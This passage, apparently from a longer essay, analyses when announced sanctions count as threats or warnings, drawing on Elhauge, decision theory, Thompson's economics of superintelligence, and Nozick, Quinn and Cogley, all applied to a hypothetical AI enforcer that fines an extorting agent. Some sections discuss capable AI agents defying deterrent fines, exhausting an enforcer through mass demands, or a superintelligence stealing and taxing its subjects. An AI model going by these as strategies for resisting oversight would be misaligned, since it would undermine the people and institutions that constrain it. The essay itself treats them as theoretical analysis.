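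Elhauge was trying to explain why American courts sometimes uphold an agreement made after one side threatened to do something it was otherwise free to do, and sometimes refuse to enforce it because of the threat. In a 1902 case, fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus 2 cents per salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the $50 became $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery there and couldn't find other fishermen in time, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the new deal. On the court's findings, the fishermen had no good reason to stop work, so they would have kept fishing if they had been unable to make the threat. Elhauge contrasts this with a version in which a rival firm has offered them $90. They would then have left anyway, and telling the company first gives it a chance to keep them.

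Elhauge applies the same idea to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health reform. Congress threatened to take existing Medicaid money (which pays for health care for people on low incomes) away from states that refused to expand the programme. The Supreme Court struck this down as coercive. Elhauge argues that Congress preferred an expanded Medicaid to the old one, and the old one to none, so it would never have cut off the existing money if doing so couldn't put pressure on the states. The court did let Congress withhold the new money from states that refused, which was a warning because Congress was offering that money only to get the expansion.

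Some blackmailers would have kept the secret if they couldn't ask for money, so their threats are contrived. Others would have published it, so a deal benefits both them and the victim. Elhauge thinks the law is right to ban those deals too, because they harm the people who would otherwise have learned the secret.

His general argument starts from how the speaker ranks three outcomes: getting what he demands, leaving things as they are, and carrying out the harm. The speaker always ranks getting what he demands first. If he would rather carry out the harm than leave things as they are, stopping him from speaking means the harm happens and the hearer loses the chance to bargain. If he would rather leave things as they are, the hearer loses nothing when he is silenced. A's threat is contrived because A gets +10 if B pays but would rather do nothing, which gives it 0, than use the device, which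 gives it −5.

People sometimes carry out contrived threats because they are angry, would lose face if they didn't, or want their next threat to work. It could make sense for A to spend 5 units destroying B's goods if this persuaded the next two victims to pay 10 each. But Elhauge doesn't count this as something A would have done anyway, since a reputation for carrying out threats would be worth nothing if nobody could make them. The enforcer therefore can't defend itself by saying that it would fine A anyway to show other agents that it follows through.

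Elhauge says that any threat that overstates the likelihood of the threatened action is also contrived, while an accurate statement of the odds is a warning. In another of Elhauge's cases, a divorcing couple who wanted to get out of buying a house threatened to resell it to someone chosen to be an undesirable neighbour. An ordinary sale might have produced such a buyer by chance, but the couple threatened to make it certain. So an enforcer that expects to catch half of all threats must not announce that it will fine every one.

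Elhauge sets aside cases where a government may compel people to do something, because coercion is then permissible whether or not its threats are contrived. So he doesn't claim that ordinary criminal penalties are contrived threats. He also sets aside threats to do something illegal, since courts already know how to handle those. A's use of the device would presumably be illegal. Whether the enforcer may compel A depends on the enforcer's authority, which is one of the things in dispute, so we can't set aside its fine as easily.

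### Fining A or disabling its device

We can apply the test to the example by supposing that each speaker's announcements have no effect on anyone. If A could not influence B or any future victim, A would not spend 5 units to destroy 40 of B's, because it would gain nothing.

Now suppose that the enforcer can't influence A or anyone else. A demands 10 units from B as before, and there is a 20% chance that A ends up using the device. If the enforcer fined A, it would lose 2 units and A would lose 30, but B would be no safer, so an enforcer that was free to choose wouldn't do it. But disabling the device would still be worthwhile. A 20% chance of B losing 40 units is an expected loss of 8, so an enforcer that cares about B's losses as much as its own would spend 2 units to prevent it, even ignoring the 10 units that B might otherwise hand over.

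| Announced act | Cost to the speaker | Effect if it influences nobody | Would the speaker do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses the device | 5 | B loses 40 | No |
| The enforcer fines A | 2 | A loses 30 | No |
| The enforcer disables the device | 2 | B avoids an expected loss of 8 | Yes |

The test therefore separates containment from fines, but not the enforcer from the extorter. The enforcer is giving a warning if it says "if you threaten B, I will disable your device". If it says "if you threaten B, I will fine you", it is in the same position as A, the extorter. Neyman's night watchman also passes the test when it warns Russia before destroying Russia's weapons, because that is containment.

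Containment doesn't always pass this test. Disabling the device is worth 2 units only if the chance of its use is above 5%, since 5% of 40 is 2. If the enforcer announced that it would disable harmless machines too, those threats would be contrived, because its only reason to disable them would be to frighten their owners. A threat can also be contrived because it demands too much. In Elhauge's example, a supplier's costs have gone up, so it won't deliver metal castings at the agreed 50 cents. If it would deliver them for 55 cents, demanding 75 is contrived. Similarly, if A can remove the danger by handing over the device, the enforcer is doing more than warning A if it also demands A's research.

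Some fines would partly pass this test. If the enforcer took 30 units from A and gave 10 of them back to B, it would have a reason to collect those 10 whether or not the fine deterred anyone. It would need a different reason to collect the other 20.

However, an act that the speaker would do anyway can still be terrible. Suppose A hates B so much that it would happily spend 5 units to destroy B's goods. A's announcement then becomes an uncontrived warning, although B is in more danger than before. An enforcer that kept the fines for itself would also pass Elhauge's test, because it would want A's 30 units whether or not anyone was deterred. Elhauge can leave such cases to other laws against destroying or taking property, but a threat ban that relied on his test alone would exempt these speakers because of their malice or greed.

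### The designer's purpose

An enforcer with no discretion would spend the 2 units on a fine even if it could influence nobody, because its rules would require it to. If we take those rules for granted, its fine is uncontrived. But the designers presumably required the fine because they wanted agents like A to expect it. They would never have created the duty if deterrence were impossible, so the contrivance is theirs rather than the enforcer's.

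Elhauge's treatment of contracts supports this objection. Someone whose threat to break a contract isn't credible might deliberately take on debts so that the other side couldn't collect damages, which would make breaking the contract worthwhile. The threat is then credible, but Elhauge still calls it contrived, because the person making it wouldn't have taken on the debts if they couldn't make the threat. He cites a court that required a reason "outside the control of the party seeking the modification". By this standard, A's automated device is clearly contrived, but so is a duty to fine that designers built into the enforcer for deterrence.

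The economist Thomas Schelling used a different test, which asks whether the speaker, just before making the threat, would want to carry out the harm. Under this test the enforcer's sanctions would count as warnings, because the enforcer is already bound by then. But as Elhauge points out, so would the threats of anyone who had made a commitment in order to threaten, including A with its automated device.

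Many criminal laws seem to exist mainly to deter, so Miotto considers a version of the objection and gives two replies. He cites the criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson, who argues that law-makers often talk about deterrence when their real reasons are different. If they were serious about deterrence, he thinks, they would write quite different laws. This may be true of parliaments, but it doesn't help the designers in the example. If they set the fine at 30 units because that was enough to make threats like A's unprofitable, they can't claim that their real reason was something other than deterrence.

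Miotto also replies that warnings deter just as well as threats, so an aim to deter doesn't prove that anyone is making a threat. That is true of the enforcer's warning about the device, which may well deter A, but the enforcer has a reason besides deterrence to disable the device. The objection is about purely deterrent fines, which have no other reason behind them.

The designers could have a reason for the duty to punish other than deterrence. Some people think that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it deters anyone, and designers who honestly believed this might have created the duty anyway. But then the size of the fine should depend on what A deserves. If A deserves to lose 10 units and the designers added 20 for deterrence, those 20 are contrived. The designers also can't give the enforcer a desire to punish so that other agents will take it seriously. Elhauge says that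 when people work themselves into a rage so that their victims will believe them, their anger is itself contrived.

A fine can also be a form of containment. If A owns 34 units and needs 5 to use the device, a fine of 30 leaves it with too few. The enforcer would then have a reason other than deterrence to impose the fine. But disabling the device also stops A from using it, for the same 2 units and without destroying 30 of A's, so containment is a good reason for the fine only when the enforcer can't reach the device.

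I think the best reply accepts that a deterrent fine is contrived and asks why contrived threats are bad. Elhauge argues that, judged in advance, both sides of a contract would be better off if neither could make such threats. He also argues that nobody needs them to reach a deal that increases the parties' combined gains, because the threatener could offer a payment instead. The fishermen, for instance, could have offered the company something in return for higher wages.

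Neither argument works well against the enforcer. A and B lose 45 units between them when A uses the device, so if a fifth of A's demands end that way, each demand destroys an average of 9 units. An agent that didn't know whether it would be A or B would want a fine that prevented this, although an agent sure of always being A would not. The enforcer also can't sensibly replace the fine with a payment, because it would have to give A more than 10 units to leave B alone, and every agent with a similar device could then demand the same.

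This gives the designers a reason to use deterrent fines even though they are contrived. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, few people think that coercion is always unjustified. But having a reason to use the fine doesn't make it a warning. If the ban forbids all contrived threats, a purely deterrent fine still breaks it.

*The Crime of Self‐Solicitation* (Sachs, 2015) argues that a law against threats would in practice unjustly punish some people for giving warnings. Sachs would instead criminalize making oneself more likely to commit a crime. A would break this rule as soon as it automated its device, so nobody would have to decide whether its message to B was a threat or a warning. The designers also made a harm more likely when they bound the enforcer to fine A, but they would break the rule only if imposing the fine were itself a crime.

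## Checking whether threat-refusing agents would obey

Elhauge's test depends on what the speaker would have done anyway. Some decision theorists who write about advanced AI use nearly the same distinction to work out which announcements a hearer should ignore. They expect capable agents to act on warnings and refuse to give in to threats. If they are right, the most capable agents would ignore a purely deterrent fine, which is a worse problem than its inconsistency.

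### Why an agent might refuse

In the example, B gives in because losing 10 units is better than losing 40. But A makes the demand only because it expects B to reason this way. If A knew that B would refuse, it could gain nothing from the demand and would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat, so it would leave B alone. For the same reason, an agent with a firm reputation for refusing threats would rarely receive them.

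But once A has made its demand, paying looks better than refusing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent should choose the act with the best effects from now on, so B should pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, defends a rival called logical decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though its choice also determined what it does in every prediction of it, including those already made.

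A common illustration is a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town only if he is going to pay on arrival. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so a causal decision theorist wouldn't pay, and the driver, foreseeing this, leaves him there. A logical decision theorist pays and gets the ride. By the same reasoning, B should refuse A, because being the kind of agent that pays attracts the demand.

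Yudkowsky also argues that an agent should never do worse than a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a 2025 forum question, quotes his example. Two players can each cooperate or betray the other, and each can also press a button that takes 100 points from both. One player could threaten to press the button unless the other cooperates and lets itself be betrayed. Nobody would try this on a rock, because a rock can't give in. Yudkowsky concludes that agents benefit from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

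This is a minority view. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on a version of the theory, and the journal rejected the paper. He published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why academic philosophers have been slow to take up the theory and why he thinks it is wrong. But an agent can also have ordinary reasons to refuse threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in encourages other people to extort you, which may be why so many people feel strongly that they shouldn't give in.

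### What counts as a threat on this view

On this account, an announcement is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off and the speaker is prepared to do it only to influence what others choose. Threat-refusing agents still pay their rent, because a landlord's warning that he will evict tenants who don't pay is not a threat in this sense. He wants the flat back so that he can let it to someone who will pay, and he would want that even if the prospect of eviction influenced nobody.

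Scott Alexander's essay *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* describes how Yudkowsky applied the idea to the 2024 American election. Some Muslim voters in Michigan were angry about the Biden administration's support for Israel and planned to vote for Donald Trump, although they expected him to support Israel even more. They hoped this would make the Democrats work harder for their votes next time. Yudkowsky told Alexander that this looked like a threat, because the voters would be hurting themselves as well as Kamala Harris, and would have no reason to do so if she were incapable of responding.

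He called the concept of a threat "not theoretically solid" and said that attempts to define it had started an enormous online argument. He also thinks that defining a threat first requires a notion of fairness, which causes difficulties for the enforcer later.

Under both this definition and Elhauge's test, the enforcer's fine is a threat and disabling A's device isn't. The definition also covers speakers that someone built or altered to make them want to carry out the harm, so the fine is still a threat if the enforcer's designers removed its discretion in order to deter.

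The definition has a serious gap, because a demand backed by violence doesn't count as a threat if the violence would be profitable. Suppose bandits demand half of a farm's harvest of 100 sacks. If they would lose the equivalent of 120 sacks in dead and wounded by fighting the farmers, attacking would leave them worse off, so the demand is a threat and the farmers should refuse. If they would lose the equivalent of only 20, they would come out 80 ahead by killing everyone and taking the whole harvest. Their demand is then not a threat, and threat-refusing farmers hand over the 50 sacks. Bandits who would lose by attacking therefore have a strong incentive to look like bandits who would gain, and the farmers have to guess which kind they are facing, which makes "never give in to threats" much harder to follow than it sounds.

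An enforcer that kept its fines would be in the same position as the stronger bandits. Its fines would fall outside this definition, as they fell outside Elhauge's test, but here the gap gives designers a bad incentive. The easiest way to get threat-refusing agents to obey is to let the enforcer profit from punishing them, which would also give it a reason to find offences.

### What A and the enforcer stand to lose

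The earlier calculation of whether a fine deters A assumed that B always pays. Suppose instead that B pays 80% of the time, and that A uses the device whenever B refuses. A gains 10 units when B pays and loses 5 when B refuses, so each demand is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 units to A on average. If the enforcer fines A 30 units half the time, A loses another 15 on average, and the demand is worth −8. A breaks even when the chance of a fine is 7/30, or about 23%.

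B loses 10 units when it pays and 40 when it refuses, an average of 16 per demand. The table compares the average result of each demand if A ignores the ban with the result if A obeys it.

| What A and the enforcer do | A | B | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A obeys the ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ignores the ban and the enforcer stops fining | +7 | −16 | 0 |
| A ignores the ban and the enforcer keeps fining | −8 | −16 | −1 |

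If neither side backs down over 100 demands, A loses 800 units and the enforcer loses 100. B loses 1,600, the same amount it would lose if the enforcer did nothing.

A causal decision theorist in A's position would look at the last row and obey. A threat-refusing agent would ask why the enforcer adopted the policy. If the enforcer had known that A would ignore the fines, it could have saved its money, and A would have got +7 instead of 0. So a threat-refusing A ignores the fines and relies on the enforcer having predicted this.

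Some defenders of threat refusal draw this conclusion about criminal law in general. They think locking criminals up or refusing to trade with them makes sense because it prevents crimes directly, but that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. Critics reply that the state has its own interest in carrying out punishments, because other people are watching. They also suggest that if everyone benefits from less crime, a more intelligent population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as we do.

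The numbers support the critics here. The enforcer loses an average of 1 unit per demand by fining A, and each demand that another agent decides not to make saves its target 16. If the enforcer cares about those targets, fining A is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than one other demand for every 16 that A makes. Such an enforcer would keep fining A even if it knew A would never change, so A would gain nothing by refusing to obey. Fining A for reputation would still count as a threat, as it does for Elhauge, but A would be better off obeying.

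An extorter can use the same argument, which *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* puts to Yudkowsky. Someone with many victims has good reason to press the button even against a rock, which can't respond to threats, because doing so keeps the other victims convinced that surrendering is their best option. If A has enough victims besides B, carrying out its threats is worthwhile for A too, and B does badly by refusing.

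Defenders of threat refusal also reply that a society of smart people would overthrow an unfair government sooner than give in to it. Nobody could overthrow an enforcer stronger than everyone else, but agents might be able to exhaust it. Suppose it has 50 units to spend on fines, which is enough for 25. If agents make 100 demands, each demand has a 25% chance of being fined, which is just enough to deter them. If they make 200, the chance falls to 12.5%, and every demand is profitable. An agent that ignores the fines alone gets no such protection, just like one person who refuses to pay tax.

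If every agent refused threats, the ban would hardly be needed, since A would lose 5 units each time it used the device and never collect anything. The worrying case is one where A ignores fines and B gives in to demands. Yudkowsky accepts that threats can make sense against an agent that is bad at decision theory. Ordinary people facing a very capable AI could easily be in B's position.

### Yudkowsky's own use of conditional force

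Yudkowsky accepts some announced force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. If North Korea built a secret data centre, he would want other countries to tell it to shut the data centre down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. This is consistent with his definition of a threat. The countries would be removing something they believed could kill everyone, so they would have a reason to attack even if no other country ever heard about it.

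His more general defence of law is that its force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and comes from a short list of known sources, so people can learn the rules and stay safe. This benefits anyone who has to live under an enforcer, but it doesn't distinguish the enforcer from A. If A always demanded 10 units and always kept its word, B could predict the device and avoid it by paying. Yudkowsky allows that predictable force can be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of the harvest for very little in return.

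### Sanctions that a selfish superintelligence would obey

Conventional economics gives a less dramatic account of when a powerful AI would obey. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the superintelligence must buy it or steal it. If it steals, the government can do nothing or pay to take the zinc back and punish the thief. The superintelligence does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and is punished.

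In the model, if the government would be better off punishing the theft than letting it go, the superintelligence expects punishment and buys the zinc. Otherwise, it steals the zinc. Its opinion of the law doesn't affect its choice.

Thompson's government gets its zinc back, so it has a reason to act after the theft even if it deters nobody. The enforcer's fine returns nothing to B. Once A has taken B's 10 units, spending another 2 on a fine adds to the losses, so in a single encounter Thompson's superintelligence would expect the enforcer not to impose it. If the enforcer could recover B's 10 units by spending 2, both the superintelligence and a threat-refusing agent would expect it to do so. They would probably disagree only about an enforcer that had bound itself in advance to impose fines that recover nothing, which the superintelligence would obey but the threat-refusing agent might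 not.

So designers could try to rely on recovery, but like any compensation, it deters much less than the fine. If B gives in 80% of the time, A's demands stay profitable under recovery until the enforcer catches A 87.5% of the time, compared with 23% under the 30-unit fine. Disabling the device before B pays has a similar weakness. If the enforcer succeeds half the time, A's demands are still worth 3.5 units each, unless the device was worth more than 7 units to A.

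The government must also be strong enough to impose sanctions. Thompson thinks that trying to punish a superintelligence far stronger than any government would be pointless. People would have to hope that there were rival superintelligences they could flee to, or that a single dominant one wanted them to stay productive.

The enforcer itself might resemble the dominant superintelligence. Suppose it could either seize 100 units from people this year and only 10 a year afterwards, because they would stop producing much, or tax them 40 units every year. In Thompson's model, it prefers the tax if it values a unit next year at least two thirds as much as a unit now. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be that patient. Its subjects would get nothing in return for the tax. But like the stronger bandits' demands, its demands wouldn't count as threats under the decision theorists'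 definition, because it profits from whatever it takes.

### Both sides can commit

The argument for refusal assumes that A will look at B's policy and adapt to it. Critics object that if B can commit to refusing whatever A does, A can likewise commit to threatening whatever B does and leave B to adapt. If both commit, A uses the device and both lose. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

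If the enforcer will certainly keep fining, A does better to obey and get 0 than to refuse and get −8. If A will certainly ignore the fines and no one else is watching, the enforcer does better to stop, which saves it 1 unit per demand. So each gains by being the one that can't change its mind. Publishing the fines first gives the enforcer no advantage over an agent that refuses to reward threats, no matter how early they were made.

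The enforcer does have the advantage that it has less to lose by persisting. If it counts B's losses as its own, it loses 16 per demand by giving up and 17 by persisting in vain, so it should persist if there is more than a one in 17 chance that A will obey. A loses 8 by persisting in vain and gains 7 if the enforcer gives up, so A should persist only if it thinks there is more than a 53% chance that the enforcer will give up, and so most agents would back down before the enforcer did.

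But A has a similar advantage over B. Making the demand and being ready to carry out the threat is worthwhile for A if B pays more than a third of the time, whereas refusing is worthwhile for B only if A will back down more than three quarters of the time. The advantage goes to whichever side can do more damage with less harm to itself, so a well-armed extorter would have it over a weak enforcer.

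Targets might be able to break the symmetry by cooperating with each other, since they all benefit from a world without threats. But threateners may have advantages too, and no one has shown that the targets' advantages are larger.

### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has a rule that avoids the choice between always giving in and never giving in. He explains it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. If 5 each is fair and the proposer offers only 4, the other player accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer keeps 6 units when the other accepts, so on average it gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, which is worse than making the fair offer. If it offers 3, the other player accepts slightly less than 5/7 of the time, so the proposer again averages slightly less than 5.

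A player who refused every unfair offer would get nothing from an offer of 4, while one who follows this rule gets about 3.3 units on average. Yudkowsky says the aim is to limit the damage when people honestly disagree about what is fair, not to punish greed. He adds that nobody has yet derived the rule from first principles.

B can use the same method against A. If B pays with probability *q*, the demand is worth 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) to A, which is negative when *q* is below one third. So B can pay slightly less than a third of the time without making extortion profitable. If A makes the demand anyway, B loses about 30 units on average, compared with 10 if it always paid. With an enforcer that fines A half the time, B could pay every time and A would still lose 5 units per demand.

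To apply the rule, though, B has to know A's fair share. That is easy here because A has no claim to B's units, so its fair share is zero. In the ultimatum game, players can use the Shapley value, a formula that divides a joint gain according to how much each party contributes to it. Neither player can get anything without the other, so each player's fair share is half.

It is harder to say what is fair between A and the enforcer. If the fair outcome is one in which nobody threatens anybody, the enforcer is asking only what it is entitled to ask, and A should obey every time. But if A thinks it is entitled to the 7 units per demand that it would make without the enforcer, it will regard the ban as an unfair offer and obey just rarely enough that the enforcer would do better not to impose fines. If the enforcer counts B's losses as its own, A will obey slightly less than one time in 17. The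 rule, the fine and the odds of paying it are the same in both cases, but A's obedience drops from 100% to under 6% because A has a different view of what it was entitled to before the enforcer arrived.

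## Checking what the punished agent was entitled to

Without an enforcer, A would make an average of 7 units per demand, but that doesn't give A a right to them. The tests so far depend on what a speaker wants, what it would do anyway and what it stands to lose, not on who owns the units. An alternative test is to compare what an announcement does to its hearer with what the hearer was entitled to. A and the enforcer look very different under that test.

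### Worse off than what?

A threat has to make its target worse off than some point of comparison, which philosophers call the *baseline*. Nozick's 1969 paper "Coercion" takes the baseline to be the normal and expected course of events. A speaker makes a threat by announcing something worse for the hearer than the baseline, and an offer by announcing something better. A baker who will hand over a loaf for £3 is making an offer, because without payment he would normally keep the loaf.

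But "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and Nozick saw that these can differ. In one case, a man who beats his slave every day says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with a usual day, but a threat compared with how the man ought to behave. In another, a dealer who usually sells drugs to an addict for money will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. This is a threat compared with a usual day, though the dealer ought not to be selling drugs at all. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the hearer would prefer, which makes both proposals threats.

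This suggestion creates a problem for the enforcer. Suppose A had been extorting B for years before the enforcer arrived. A would much prefer the usual course of events, in which it collects 10 units each time, to the one morality requires. The usual course is therefore A's baseline, as it is the addict's, which makes the enforcer's fine a threat.

The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline in his book *Coercion* (1987). On his theory, a proposal coerces someone only if it was wrong to make and leaves them no reasonable alternative. How frightened they are and what they are used to don't settle whether they were coerced.

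The table applies both kinds of baseline to the example. It assumes that B pays if A threatens it, that A would use the device if B refused, and that the enforcer catches A every time.

| Agent and choice | Result without the announcement | Result with it | Was the agent entitled to the first result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps its 10 units | 0 | −40 | Yes |
| A takes 10 units from B by a threat | +10 | −20 | No |
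| A leaves B alone | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both agents have lost something they could do before. B can no longer keep its units in peace, and A can no longer extort at a profit. But only B has lost something it was entitled to, because A isn't fined if it leaves B alone.

One check is to ask what each agent would get back if the pressure were undone. *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail* (Dominiak and Wysocki, 2025) quotes Wertheimer's point that a successful claim of coercion puts a person back where they were before they agreed. If B pays and then pleads coercion, it gets back 10 units that belong to it, whereas if A drops its demand for fear of the fine and makes the same plea, it could get back only the chance to extort B.

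However, a moral baseline can imply that rightful force isn't force at all. Nozick held in 1974 that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that, by this definition, a man whom the state rightly imprisons isn't forced to stay in prison. He obviously is, and the enforcer obviously puts pressure on A. More plausibly, the enforcer pressures A without wronging it, which is a version of the answer that the ban covers only wrongful threats.

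The argument also has a gap. The table shows that A had no right to extort B, but not that the enforcer has a right to destroy 30 of A's units. Card players may not burn down a cheat's house just because he had no right to cheat. A was entitled to keep those 30 units before it made its demand, so the argument needs a reason why it no longer is.

### Force that protects freedom

Immanuel Kant offered an explanation in the *Doctrine of Right*, the part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with law. He thought each person has a right to as much freedom as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Someone who goes beyond this hinders another person's freedom. Force that stops him is the "hindering of a hindrance to freedom", so it is consistent with everyone's freedom.

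Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009), a detailed modern reading of Kant, explains why Kant wouldn't accept the objection that the enforcer hinders A's own freedom. On Ripstein's reading, you are free if nobody else decides what you do with your body and your property, however many options you have. Police who free a hostage use force against the kidnapper and spoil his plans, but they don't take over anything that was his to decide. Similarly, when the enforcer disables A's device, A loses a way of controlling B's goods, which A never had a right to control.

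The enforcer has to be careful not to take away anything A is entitled to. For example, if A also uses the device to clear rocks from its own land, the enforcer should block only the use against B if possible.

Fines are harder to justify in this way. Once B has paid, making A return the 10 units undoes the wrong, but destroying 30 of A's units gives nothing back to B. Ripstein's answer is roughly that the penalty and the prohibition belong together. If the law announced a penalty and never imposed it, A could exempt itself from the rule whenever it liked, and B's freedom would depend on A's choice again. This explains why there must be some penalty better than it explains why the penalty should be 30 units rather than 12.

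### Quinn's machines

In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), the American philosopher Warren Quinn tries to show that punishment violates no rights, even though it takes away liberty and property that people would normally have a right to keep. He argues that people first have a right to threaten punishment, and that the right to impose it follows. This reverses the natural assumption that a community may threaten punishment because it has a right to punish. Applied to the example, his argument has four steps.

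1. B may use force to defend itself, for instance by smashing the device as A reaches for the button.
2. B may also protect itself by threatening. If it can't stop A directly, it may try to put A off by making sure that A will suffer afterwards.
3. B may therefore build a machine that detects any extortion by A and destroys 30 of A's units in response. The machine acts too late to prevent the extortion that sets it off. But A knows about it in advance and can avoid it by leaving B alone, so switching it on violates none of A's rights.
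4. It makes no moral difference whether a machine imposes the loss or a person does so under the same rule. B, or someone acting on its behalf, may therefore fine A.

A's device, if automated, would work much like B's machine. The test of what a speaker would do anyway did not easily distinguish an enforcer with no discretion from an extorter with none. Quinn's argument easily distinguishes them, because only B's machine protects things that belong to its owner.

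Step 4 has attracted the most criticism. Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, points out that it isn't obvious how warning someone of a harm helps justify inflicting it after they have ignored the warning. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, thinks the machine hides this difficulty. Someone who switches on a machine makes a single decision, while the machine may still prevent a wrong. A person who punishes by hand has to decide again after the threat has failed, when it is too late to prevent that wrong. She argues that Quinn needs to justify this second decision and that using the machine as his example lets him skip it.

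Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, adds that someone who sets up the machine only foresees that it may hurt people, whereas a judge who sentences an offender intends to hurt him. Many people think a foreseen harm is easier to justify than an intended one.

Both criticisms have less force against an AI enforcer than against a human court. If the enforcer must fine every agent that makes a threat and can't waive the fine, its designers have built Quinn's machine, and they can stop at step 3. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because Quinn's machine reacts to a wrong mechanically, while the enforcer has to work out whether A's message was a threat. An AI capable of that might also understand that it is about to harm A, and intend that harm.

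Step 3 needs limits too. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander uses a similar argument and, Finkelstein reports, accepts its implication that a town may set up a machine gun to fire automatically at anyone who walks on the courthouse lawn, if it has publicised the gun well enough. Quinn ties the right to threaten to the right of self-defence, which rules out the machine gun. Finkelstein thinks this is still too permissive, because a woman may kill a man if that is the only way to stop him from raping her, but most people think death is too severe a punishment for rape.

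### Shifting the harm onto the wrongdoer

Cogley's defense of punishment starts from a principle of fairness and does not involve machines. If A's wrongdoing makes it inevitable that either A or B will suffer harm, it is fair for A to suffer it. Punishment can satisfy this principle even though the crime is already over, because letting an offender go unpunished makes further attacks more likely. Unlike Quinn, Cogley justifies punishment by the harm it will prevent rather than by the threat that came before it.

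The principle has two restrictions that both affect the enforcer. The first is that the harm must be necessary for protection. In Cogley's example, a woman on holiday in Colorado may not injure a man who is trying to get her marijuana if she could escape by blowing smoke in his face. Likewise, the enforcer may not fine A if disabling the device would protect everyone just as well. A fine could still be necessary if the enforcer found the device too late, or if other agents had devices that it couldn't find.

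The second restriction is that the harm to A must not be out of proportion to the harm it prevents. This limits how well fines can deter. Suppose the enforcer may never fine A more than the 40 units that A threatened to destroy. If B always pays, a fine of 40 deters A only when A thinks the chance of being fined is more than one in four. If the chance were one in 20, the fine would have to exceed 200 units, which is over the limit, so the enforcer would have to get better at catching A or rely on containment.

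### Threatening what one has a right to do

If the enforcer has a right to fine A, it may seem to have a right to threaten the fine too. That inference assumes that a threat is wrong if, and only if, the threatened act is wrong. Berman (2010) says in *Blackmail* that this rule generally holds. Sachs defends it by arguing that threatening to do wrong gives the speaker a motive to form the intention to do it.

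*On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2017) gives some good examples in favour of this check. A boss may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't finish his reports by the end of the day, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even though the employee would much rather lose the tyres than the job. A private detective may refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays her $1,000, but a police detective may not, because she has a duty to look for them.

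A's demand fails the simple rule, since A has no right to destroy 40 of B's units. Whether the enforcer's announcement passes depends on how the fine is justified. Under White's version of the rule, the test is whether the threatened act would be wrong *independently*. He adds, citing Quinn, that an act doesn't pass merely because it carries out a threat that was permissible to make. Quinn's argument justifies the fine in just that way, so a designer who relies on it can't also use the simple rule to show that the announcement was innocent. Cogley's argument fits the rule better, because it justifies the fine by the harm the fine prevents.

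Blackmail is the standard counterexample to the rule. Suppose Red knows that Gold is having an affair and is allowed to tell Gold's spouse. Red is also allowed to ask Gold for money. But demanding money for keeping quiet seems clearly wrong, and it is a crime. Elhauge's case for banning blackmail rests partly on the interests of the people who would otherwise have learned the secret, but Gold seems to have a complaint too.

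Some people, such as the libertarians Murray Rothbard and Walter Block, keep the simple rule and accept that blackmail should be legal because gossip is. Dominiak and Wysocki, who write for a libertarian journal, disagree, arguing that some blackmail is fraud because the blackmailer lies about whether he would tell. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* saves the rule in a different way, by arguing that Red would act wrongly in telling Gold's spouse if the point was to hurt Gold.

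The puzzle matters here because some threats the ban is meant to stop resemble blackmail. In Neyman's example of extortion between countries, the threatened pictures of Muhammad are legal to draw in the United States, and many people think anyone has a right to draw them. Alice's threat to Bob would also be lawful to carry out if the law where she lives lets her treat her animals as she likes. A ban that covered only threats of unlawful acts would miss both threats.

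*Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) takes nearly the opposite view to the libertarians, treating all threats as presumptively impermissible but often justified all things considered. A ban based on this view would apply to the United States and Alice unless they could justify their threats. It would also require the enforcer to justify its own announcements, which seems reasonable for a body that nobody can resist.

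### What the speaker demands, and why

In a 2017 article, the political philosopher Niko Kolodny asked "What Makes Threats Wrong?" The amount of pressure can't be the whole answer, since the threat to fire the employee puts more pressure on him than the threat to his tyres. White argues that taking away options isn't the answer either. If I threaten to pour beer on your head for sitting at the bar, you can no longer both sit there and stay dry. You also can't do both if I take the last stool, but that doesn't wrong you.

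In White's own view, a wrongful threat shifts responsibility onto someone who shouldn't have to bear it. A mugger is responsible for making sure she doesn't shoot anyone. When she says "your money or your life", she leaves that responsibility to her victim, who now has to hand over his wallet to prevent a murder. She is still to blame if she shoots, but he has to take her possible crime into account when deciding what to do with his own money, and she has arranged this to get her way.

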